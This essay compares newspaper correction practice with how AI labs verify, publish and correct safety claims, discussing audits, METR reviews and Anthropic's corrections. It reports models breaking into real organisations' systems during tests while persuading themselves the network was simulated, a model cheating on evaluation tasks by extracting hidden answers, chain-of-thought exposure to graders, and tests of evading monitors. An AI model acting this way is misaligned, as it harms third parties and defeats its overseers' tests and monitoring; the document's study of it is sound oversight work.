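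Even if everyone agreed on the count, it would not show how accurate Verify is. A newsroom's correction rate is the share of its stories that contain errors multiplied by the share of those stories that it corrects. A newsroom that has errors in 10% of its stories and corrects half of those has a correction rate of 5%, the same as one that has errors in 50% of its stories and corrects a tenth of those.

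Maier's ten newspapers show how misleading the comparison can be. They corrected 23 of the roughly 2,500 stories that sources reviewed, or about 1%. By Rose's measure they would look five times better than BBC Verify, although sources had found errors in about half of their stories and the newspapers had left nearly all of those uncorrected. (The true rate may be a little higher, because Maier looked for corrections only to stories in which the source had found an error.)

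Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The *Times* published an average of one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. When Hoyt complained in 2007 that the paper had already misspelled 269 names that year, Shafer replied that the paper was probably catching more mistakes because it now invited complaints by email and a free phone line. *The Guardian* published 2,604 corrections in the year to March 2015, far more than Mayes's average of about 1,400 a year. Its readers' editor at the time, Chris Elliott, warned in iMediaEthics' *30,000 complaints to Guardian in 12 months, 2,604 corrections* that the total was not an accurate guide to the number of errors, or even of amendments.

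To find out whether BBC Verify is careless or just open about its mistakes, someone outside the team would have to check a random sample of its stories for errors, including stories with no correction, and count how many of those errors the BBC had already admitted.

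## How do AI labs check safety claims, and can readers verify them?

Outsiders can recheck a newsroom's stories because much of the evidence, such as speeches, statistics and witnesses, exists outside the newsroom. Most of the evidence for an AI lab's safety claims exists only inside the lab, so the lab's own checks matter more.

### From test run to published sentence

A claim that a model can't help a novice build a biological weapon starts with a test run. Staff choose a version of the model, give it tasks and tools, and let it make one or more attempts. A program or a human expert grades the answers. Analysts turn the grades into a score and interpret it. Someone then drafts the text, and colleagues and executives review it.

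Analysts' choices can change a test result a great deal. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts at each task. The example comes from *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a blog post by the critic who runs the website AI Lab Watch.

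For example, if a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 65% of the tasks within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both scores would be accurate, but the 65% is more relevant to a hacker who can keep trying. Extra attempts make no difference if the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others.

Testers also have to get the model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available software for letting it use tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. A low score may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, still published with its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic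 admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

A lab can publish a safety finding within a day of reaching it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its coming model Astra, based on expert assessments and tests from "over the past few days". Further tests convinced the company that Astra did meet its Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Speed was reasonable here because the announcement was a warning and "cannot rule out" was suitably cautious. A claim that a model is safe needs slower checking, because people who rely on it may take fewer precautions.

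### Who can object, and who decides?

OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe how each company reviews the evidence.

| Lab | Who can object | Who decides | Who compares the published text with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, and any employee through a policy for raising concerns | Company leadership | The rules on governance and disclosure name nobody |
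| Anthropic | Staff who comment on the draft, and any employee who suspects a breach of the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy names nobody |
| Google DeepMind | The description of risk management does not specify | A launch review forum, for model releases | The description of risk management names nobody |

OpenAI staff compile a model's test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a team of internal safety leaders. The group decides whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold, or asks for more research. If it has, the group also reads a report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

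OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, so they could notice if a system card exaggerates them. The public gets a version that OpenAI may redact or summarise. Shortening a careful finding can easily turn it into a stronger claim, which is a good reason to have a second person compare the summary with the original.

Some of these procedures may have changed. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after finding that Astra might have reached that level. It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team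 in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Anthropic's policy has more detail on how the company prepares a risk report. Specialists at the company assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. After approving the report, they send it with the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

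Sending the specialists' comments to the board is a good rule, because the board can see the objections the authors faced as well as the resulting text. At *Der Spiegel*, checkers' marks beside rejected corrections have a similar use. But Anthropic's policy does not require the company to publish the comments, so readers can't tell whether the specialists disagreed.

Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Juan Moreno had no comparable route at *Der Spiegel*. However, an exaggerated sentence in a system card might not count as a breach. The policy's roughly annual outside review examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

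Google DeepMind tests a new model to see how close it is to a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it could pose a severe risk without safeguards. If the model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the "appropriate corporate governance body" would review the safety case before general release, and Google (2026) says the Launch Review forum approves model releases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports much of the latest update but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

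The labs admit these decisions involve a lot of judgement. Google DeepMind expects that its assessments will often be partly subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A checker can't verify such a judgement against a spreadsheet, but could make sure that the published text presents it as a judgement and reports the evidence on both sides.

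Labs may do more checking than they describe, and an engineer who comments on a draft may well notice a wrong percentage. But reviewers mainly decide whether a model is safe enough, and they could get that right while missing a false sentence on page 180. *The New Yorker* employs fact-checkers specifically to find such errors in its articles.

### Three audits of published claims

Several researchers have tried to measure how much of the information developers publish can be confirmed by outsiders. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on six points, to test whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to evaluate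 the claim.

Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of everything these developers publish, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. For safety claims, the figures were 26.3% and 28.1%.

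These percentages depend heavily on how we treat the middle grade, which covers the remaining 42% of claims. If "verifiable" meant having at least some support, the overall figure would be about 80% instead of 38%. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, but this reflects chance variation in the sample, not possible differences in how graders would separate the grades.

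*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. Simula examined whether outsiders could reproduce the main results. It found that they could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark scores, because the tests needed Anthropic's internal software, its own evaluation methods, a great deal of computing power, or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

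When Simula published this, nobody outside Anthropic could have rerun even the simplest test, because the company had shut down both models for every user in response to a US export control order. Even a complete description of a test doesn't help readers much if they can't access the model.

Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented results it did disclose. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic included this result in the card, but Simula objected that it appeared beneath a reassuring headline. A ratio alone can also exaggerate a risk, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% matters less than one from 10% to 70%. But anyone who read only the headline would have missed a result that made the model look less safe.

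The three audits measured different things, so their results can't be combined or ranked. Chaudhury checked whether readers had enough information to validate a claim, Mahule graded how well the available documentation supported it, and Simula examined whether outsiders could reproduce headline results. If a lab published detailed records of a test on a model it never released, Mahule might grade the claim as well supported. But the claim would probably fail Chaudhury's test for lack of access, and Simula's researchers could not reproduce the result.

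The samples also differ. Many developers on Hugging Face are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and HELM's reports describe tests that Stanford researchers ran themselves. Mahule's 26.3% therefore does not estimate how many of the leading labs' safety claims are well supported.

Other researchers have examined what evaluation reports leave out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares labs' reports on their chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and calls for more openness where reporting is limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Readers need this context to judge a report, but a report that includes it can still be wrong.

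A claim that lacks some details may still be true. Epoch AI, a research group, ran its own tests with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025. Most developers' published scores closely matched its results. This is good evidence that labs rarely inflate that kind of score. But outsiders can run GPQA on any model they can use, so a lab that cheated would risk exposure. The risk is much lower when a lab tests an unreleased version with private questions.

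### Do the results support the conclusions?

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research and policy, suggests judging whether a test supports a claim by asking exactly what the company claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. Stein-Perlman argued in a June 2025 post that the leading labs mostly failed to connect their tests to their claims.

OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of its o3 model's knowledge and troubleshooting skills. The model did well on the first and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 already had the dangerous capability, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise.

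He found similar gaps at the other labs. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests to support its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, but did not compare the model with human experts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but did not explain which tests led to that conclusion. In cybersecurity, it reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, although the earlier model had passed two of the three.

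Stein-Perlman also thought the labs were underestimating their models. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even if that is true, readers still need to know why the older model scored about twice as high in METR's tests.

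Stein-Perlman mainly wanted labs to explain how they interpret their results and what results would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". No lab replied in the comments under the post. One commenter asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman doubted that the results had much effect on the companies' decisions.

Anthropic's current policy partly meets the request. It requires risk reports to give the company's reasoning for each type of threat as well as its test results. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is understandable when the tests become too easy within months. Without that detail, though, the company can look at the results before deciding how much they matter, and readers have no earlier commitment to hold it to.

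The models in the post are long out of date, and labs now acknowledge that their models have some of the dangerous capabilities they used to deny, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI with Astra. The labs now have to argue that their safeguards work. This raises Stein-Perlman's question again, because a safeguard may have stopped every attack in a test only because the attackers were weak.

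### Wrong, unsupported or withheld

A lab's safety claim can fail in three ways, which critics often group together as a lack of verifiability. The claim may be false. It may be unsupported by the lab's evidence, even if it is true. Or the lab may have good evidence but withhold it.

A lab's safety claim can be true but poorly supported. Meta ran some hacking tests on one of its models and concluded that it had no dangerous capabilities. Other researchers then used better methods to elicit the model's capabilities and raised its score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman believes the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have established this, and the same method might have missed a dangerous model.

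Anthropic's withdrawn statement that Claude "believed" it was in a simulation was also unsupported. It may have been wrong as well, but nobody can tell from the chain of thought alone.

Labs sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. A detailed record of a model's answers about biological weapons could help someone make one. If a lab publishes its test questions, developers may also train later models on them, deliberately or not, which makes the scores meaningless. Anthropic allows redactions for public safety, privacy, legal obligations and intellectual property, and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly give such reasons for limiting access, and that limited access also makes it easier for them to misrepresent their systems.

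Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse than public safety for withholding information. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores how much the company disclosed about its models. The first 18 points concern training data, and Anthropic earned only three of them. It declined to give the total amount of data, calling this proprietary. Disclosing the figure might help a competitor, but it's hard to see how it would help someone plan an attack.

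Outside readers cannot tell whether a lab has withheld its evidence or never had it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. The reasoning that Stein-Perlman could not find for o3 may have been in the internal Capabilities Report, or OpenAI may never have worked it out. OpenAI could have published more of the reasoning if it existed; otherwise, it needed to run better tests or make a weaker claim.

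An outside reviewer with confidential access could examine withheld evidence for readers, much as *The New Yorker*'s checkers do with unnamed sources. Under its policy, Anthropic asks such reviewers to judge whether a redaction hides anything important to their disagreements with the report. But the policy requires a full external review only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

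## What have labs done when a published safety claim was wrong?

Newspapers and AI labs mostly correct names, dates and numbers. In 2026 Anthropic also corrected some errors that mattered more, the most serious being its explanation of why its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems.

### Names, quotations and one important word

On 8 April 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, a day after publishing it. According to the changelog on the card's second page, Anthropic fixed two typos in model names and removed a quotation that it had credited to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The quotation was in a section of impressions and anecdotes, and no safety conclusion depended on it. But a checker who asked for the original conversation would probably have caught the mistake.

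The same changelog mentions corrected findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare, without giving the old findings or the new ones. A reader who had already cited them would have to compare two versions of a document of more than 240 pages. The correction to the Opus 4.8 card is much more useful. In it, Anthropic gives both wordings: "a 1M token limit" became "an unlimited token budget". (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.)

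Anthropic corrected its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 twice. On 11 June it replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures and made other small fixes. It also rewrote its description of one safeguard because the safeguard had changed, which a newspaper would call an update. On 25 June, Anthropic admitted that the card described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in place when it ran the published tests. This was a small error about a small test, but anyone trying to reproduce the score would have used the wrong method.

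In the 25 June changelog, Anthropic also corrected one word in the executive summary. It had written there that the risk from misalignment "is low", but had rated it "very low" in the detailed section, which is a different rating on the company's scale. In September, Anthropic raised its rating for the next models from "very low" to "low". Anyone comparing the September card with the uncorrected June summary would have found "low" in both and concluded that nothing had changed.

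Some corrections are labelled as clarifications. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, describes an exercise in which staff tried to get bad behaviour past the system that monitors training. Three days after publication, the company revised the passage "to clarify" that the exercise covered only one key component of that system. It also narrowed a statement about future risks, which now applies only to failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview. Both changes reduce what the document claims, but someone skimming the changelog could easily take them for improvements in style, which shows why the Associated Press bans "clarifies" from factual corrections.

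### Two charts that made models look less honest

The Mythos Preview card includes a test of whether a model will tell users that they are wrong. Testers make something up, such as a theory, and ask the model one question about whether it exists and another about how people typically apply it. Anthropic counts the model as dishonest if it rejects the theory in answer to the first question but treats it as real in answer to the second.

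A chart captioned "Dishonesty rate" shows Mythos Preview with the highest score, 80%. But according to the text below it, Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the models and the most likely to challenge a false premise, so the label is almost certainly reversed. A chart of "hallucination rates" two pages later appears to have the same problem. Mythos Preview has the highest bars, but according to the text it hallucinated least.

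Anthropic did not fix the "Dishonesty rate" caption in its corrections of 8 April. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page about the card, the company made further corrections on 14 April. The page does not list them, so it is unclear whether they covered the charts.

OpenAI made a more public mistake when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A livestream chart of deception rates in coding tasks showed 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for the older o3, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. The written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the error a "mega chart screwup" on social media the same day.

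Both errors made the lab's own model look worse than its actual results, so neither looks like an attempt to mislead. Readers could also see that something was wrong, because the charts contradicted the text or themselves. If a lab accidentally published a flattering number that agreed with its text, readers would have no such clue, and staff would have less reason to check it. To catch that kind of error, someone has to compare the chart with the underlying data before publication.

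### A training error that weakened the evidence

A lab can also report a test accurately and later find that something in training has made the result less informative. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the software that grades Mythos Preview during training access to the model's chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in each of which the model attempts a task and receives a score. These tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and mathematics. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

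Labs want to use a model's chain of thought as evidence, so they try to keep it from the grader. If a model scores better when its reasoning looks good, training may teach it to write such reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Similarly, an editor can learn a lot from a reporter's notebook, but less if the reporter expected to be paid according to what was in it.

Anthropic did not know how much the training error had changed Mythos Preview, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, which asks a model to complete a side task without revealing it, the success rate in runs with long chains of thought had risen from about 0% to 3.8%. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, so the error may not have caused the rise.

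*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for accidentally training against its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once. Anthropic had already found a separate error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in a much smaller number of episodes. It had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the earlier error, and estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks.

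Redwood also suggests that somebody could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the grader received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 would include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But the inspector would have had to know that the grader was not supposed to see the reasoning. The earlier Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly have missed it.

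Redwood does not think the episode discredits Anthropic's safety work in general. It points out that the company relied little on the chain of thought for the conclusions in its risk report, and it thanks Anthropic for disclosing the problem. One of its researchers guesses that Claude models do put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models, but that these accidents are not the main cause. (OpenAI has disclosed a similar training error of its own.)

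The disclosure was harder to find than it should have been. The report's introduction mentions errors in "training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes", but the 8% figure first appears on page 14. The news about Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 is a single sentence on that page, in a report about a different model, where someone relying on the earlier models' own cards would be unlikely to look. A newspaper that found a flaw in two old articles would normally put a note on each.

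### Why Anthropic withdrew its verdict on the break-ins

In its post of 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged the three break-ins to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, people had set up the tests badly by leaving internet access open, and the models had behaved more or less reasonably because their instructions said they had no internet access.

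In September Anthropic withdrew that verdict. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open internet connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and that the models never pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

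The July post already contained evidence against its conclusion. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and continued anyway. It also quoted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, before the model persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. For the September assessment, Anthropic tested whether the models' written statements about their situation explained their actions.

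The most informative test used a method the company calls resampling. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the original record, changed the evidence it saw, and watched what it did next. At one decision point, when given stronger signs of a real network, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. If the model had taken these actions because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made them less common.

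Mythos 5's belief about whether it was in a simulation did affect its behavior when the evidence was unambiguous. After researchers inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. The July explanation was therefore partly right, but it described uncertainty as sincere conviction and didn't explain why a model that had reason to doubt it was in a simulation never properly tested whether it was.

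A second experiment produced a larger difference but is harder to interpret. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. Anthropic concludes that the model could recognise the evidence but that its situation biased it. However, the fresh copies had not seen the instruction saying there was no internet access, which could reasonably change how a model reads ambiguous evidence. The copies were also asked directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model only mentioned the question when it came up in its reasoning.

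This objection does not apply to the way Mythos 5's answers changed during the run. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and later almost to zero, although the instruction about internet access had not changed and signs of a real network had accumulated. The model also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% when they did not.

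When Mythos 5 did concede some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down the action in only 7%. Researchers also used software that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, this software produced text suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic gives these readings little weight because the text can be fabricated.

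The other two models had different problems. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The third, an unreleased research model, had stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. In July Anthropic found this encouraging and took it as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, though it said it needed more tests. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

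If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely. Either way, the good behaviour reported in July was partly luck, and nobody could have known that from a single run.

Anthropic's July mistake resembles *Rolling Stone*'s, because in both cases the investigators relied on one source's account and did not look hard enough for evidence that could contradict it. The September assessment also has weaknesses, since AI graders classified most of the answers and staff could not check all of them by hand. Anthropic also still trusts the chain of thought and the models' answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience with those two. But the new verdict depends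 less on knowing what a model believed, and mostly describes how the models handled evidence and what they did. Outsiders can examine this for Mythos 5 because Anthropic has published the record of that incident.

### How a fourth incident turned up

The July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agents that did the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed runs in August, while gathering records for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

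Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed all of these. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

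Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about one time in twenty. The result also does not rule out milder incidents. Anthropic has examined the fourth incident only briefly, and its first impression is that it was no worse than the others.

### How the notices compare with newsroom corrections

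Anthropic's notices meet some newsroom standards better than others.

| What Anthropic corrected | Does it give the wrong and right versions? | Where is the notice? | Does it explain the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit in the Opus 4.8 card | Yes | Changelog, page 2 | No |
| Quotation from the wrong model | It names both models but omits the quotation | Changelog, page 2 | No |
| "Low" risk in the June summary | Yes | Changelog, page 2 | No |
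| July verdict on the break-ins | Yes | In the September assessment | Partly |

The changelog entries are all dated, and they appear at the front of the card, which is more prominent than the foot of a web page, where the AP puts its corrections. But these cards run to hundreds of pages, and many readers go straight to the section they need. In the June card, nothing next to the corrected phrase "very low" shows that Anthropic changed it.

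The changelogs also do not link to the earlier versions, though outsiders keep some of them. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, saved copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 card from 8 and 14 July. Between those dates, Anthropic added a changelog for an update on 10 July. The site's automated summary lists 251 altered sentences but no apparent change to the safety findings. However, ConductAtlas states on the same page that it cannot compare the text of the two files, so the summary is not much use as a check. Anthropic could easily keep every version online.

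The September assessment explains the error better. Anthropic states what it claimed in July, why it made the claim and why it no longer holds it. It attributes the error to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a fair excuse for publishing an incomplete analysis but not for stating it so confidently. In July, the company could have reported that the models had called their targets simulated and left open whether the models believed it.

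The assessment's introduction describes the new findings at length, but the statement that the July verdict was wrong comes about fifteen paragraphs in. On 9 September the July post had a dated note at the foot correcting the name of an evaluation, but no notice that Anthropic had withdrawn the main conclusion. The company may have added one since. Without it, people who follow an old link will read the withdrawn conclusion as if it still stood.

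Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour after it releases their system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. This could become something like a newsroom's corrections policy if the criteria also cover how the company marks documents that turn out to be wrong.

### Why most of the known cases are Anthropic's

Anthropic appears most often in this record partly because it publishes so much. It issues cards of several hundred pages, separate risk reports and long accounts of its own incidents, so it has more chances to make mistakes and outsiders have more material to check. It also lists small corrections that another company might make silently. As with newspapers, a long list of corrections doesn't prove careless work.

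OpenAI has some similar practices. Its card for GPT-6.2 has a log of changes. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and that disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's corrections can't show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI make fewer errors in their safety documents, or how many they have fixed without publishing a notice.

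## How independent are the outside reviewers of labs' claims?

Labs sometimes show confidential evidence to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public whether it supports the labs' safety claims. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did at least five such reviews between June and November 2026, two at OpenAI and three at Anthropic. In each case, the lab could stop METR from publishing some of what it had learned.

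None of the labs paid for this work. METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take gifts from employees of the leading ones. The labs do give it a lot of free tokens for running their models. Financially, METR is more independent of Anthropic than *The New Yorker*'s checkers are of the magazine, which pays their salaries. But a reviewer also needs access, which only the lab can grant.

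### The terms of five engagements

| METR's report | Time and access | The lab's power over the text | What METR disclosed about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, June) | Remote use of the model, with and without guardrails, and its raw chain of thought | Approval before publication | No changes to conclusions |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, August) | Six days on OpenAI's premises | Redaction | No important redactions except those noted |
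| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report (Anthropic, October) | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor edits |
| Review of the automated-research section of the same report (Anthropic, November) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | A description of every important redaction |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research (Anthropic, November) | Eleven weeks, internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of most of the key evidence |

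METR ran the June test under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

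Anthropic had even more power over the October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed it entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only small changes to wording and method after hearing its comments. In November Anthropic had rights over only non-public information, yet it removed far more, probably because METR had seen far more. Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight". They read one finished report, and a reviewer who does that learns few secrets that a lab would want to cut.

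The engagements also differed greatly in length. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or nearly 140 working days. The August investigation at OpenAI had three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research who was contracting with METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on the premises in total, which is at most 18 working days among the three of them.

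The labs also helped choose the questions. Anthropic wrote the claims that METR assessed in the two reviews of its risk report. In the longer assessment, METR studied the broader question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but it did prevent METR from making one on a subject where outsiders have little besides the company's word.

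METR had more freedom in June, because it used its own set of software tasks. It tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts. METR published all three results and called none of them robust.

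OpenAI approved this unflattering post, which suggests that its staff kept to the informal understanding. METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR's own measurement was so uncertain that it answered this question, the most important one for safety, using the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

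### What METR found in the private risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" described this more informatively than "less than two".

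Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate of 1.97, which is less than two. But it left out its own doubt, and nobody could have discovered the omission from the public report. In their published rules, none of the three leading labs assigns anyone to compare a report's wording with the evidence behind it. METR did this for at least one sentence, but its review appeared more than two months later.

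The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model must meet two conditions to reach it. Overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation must also plausibly be the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

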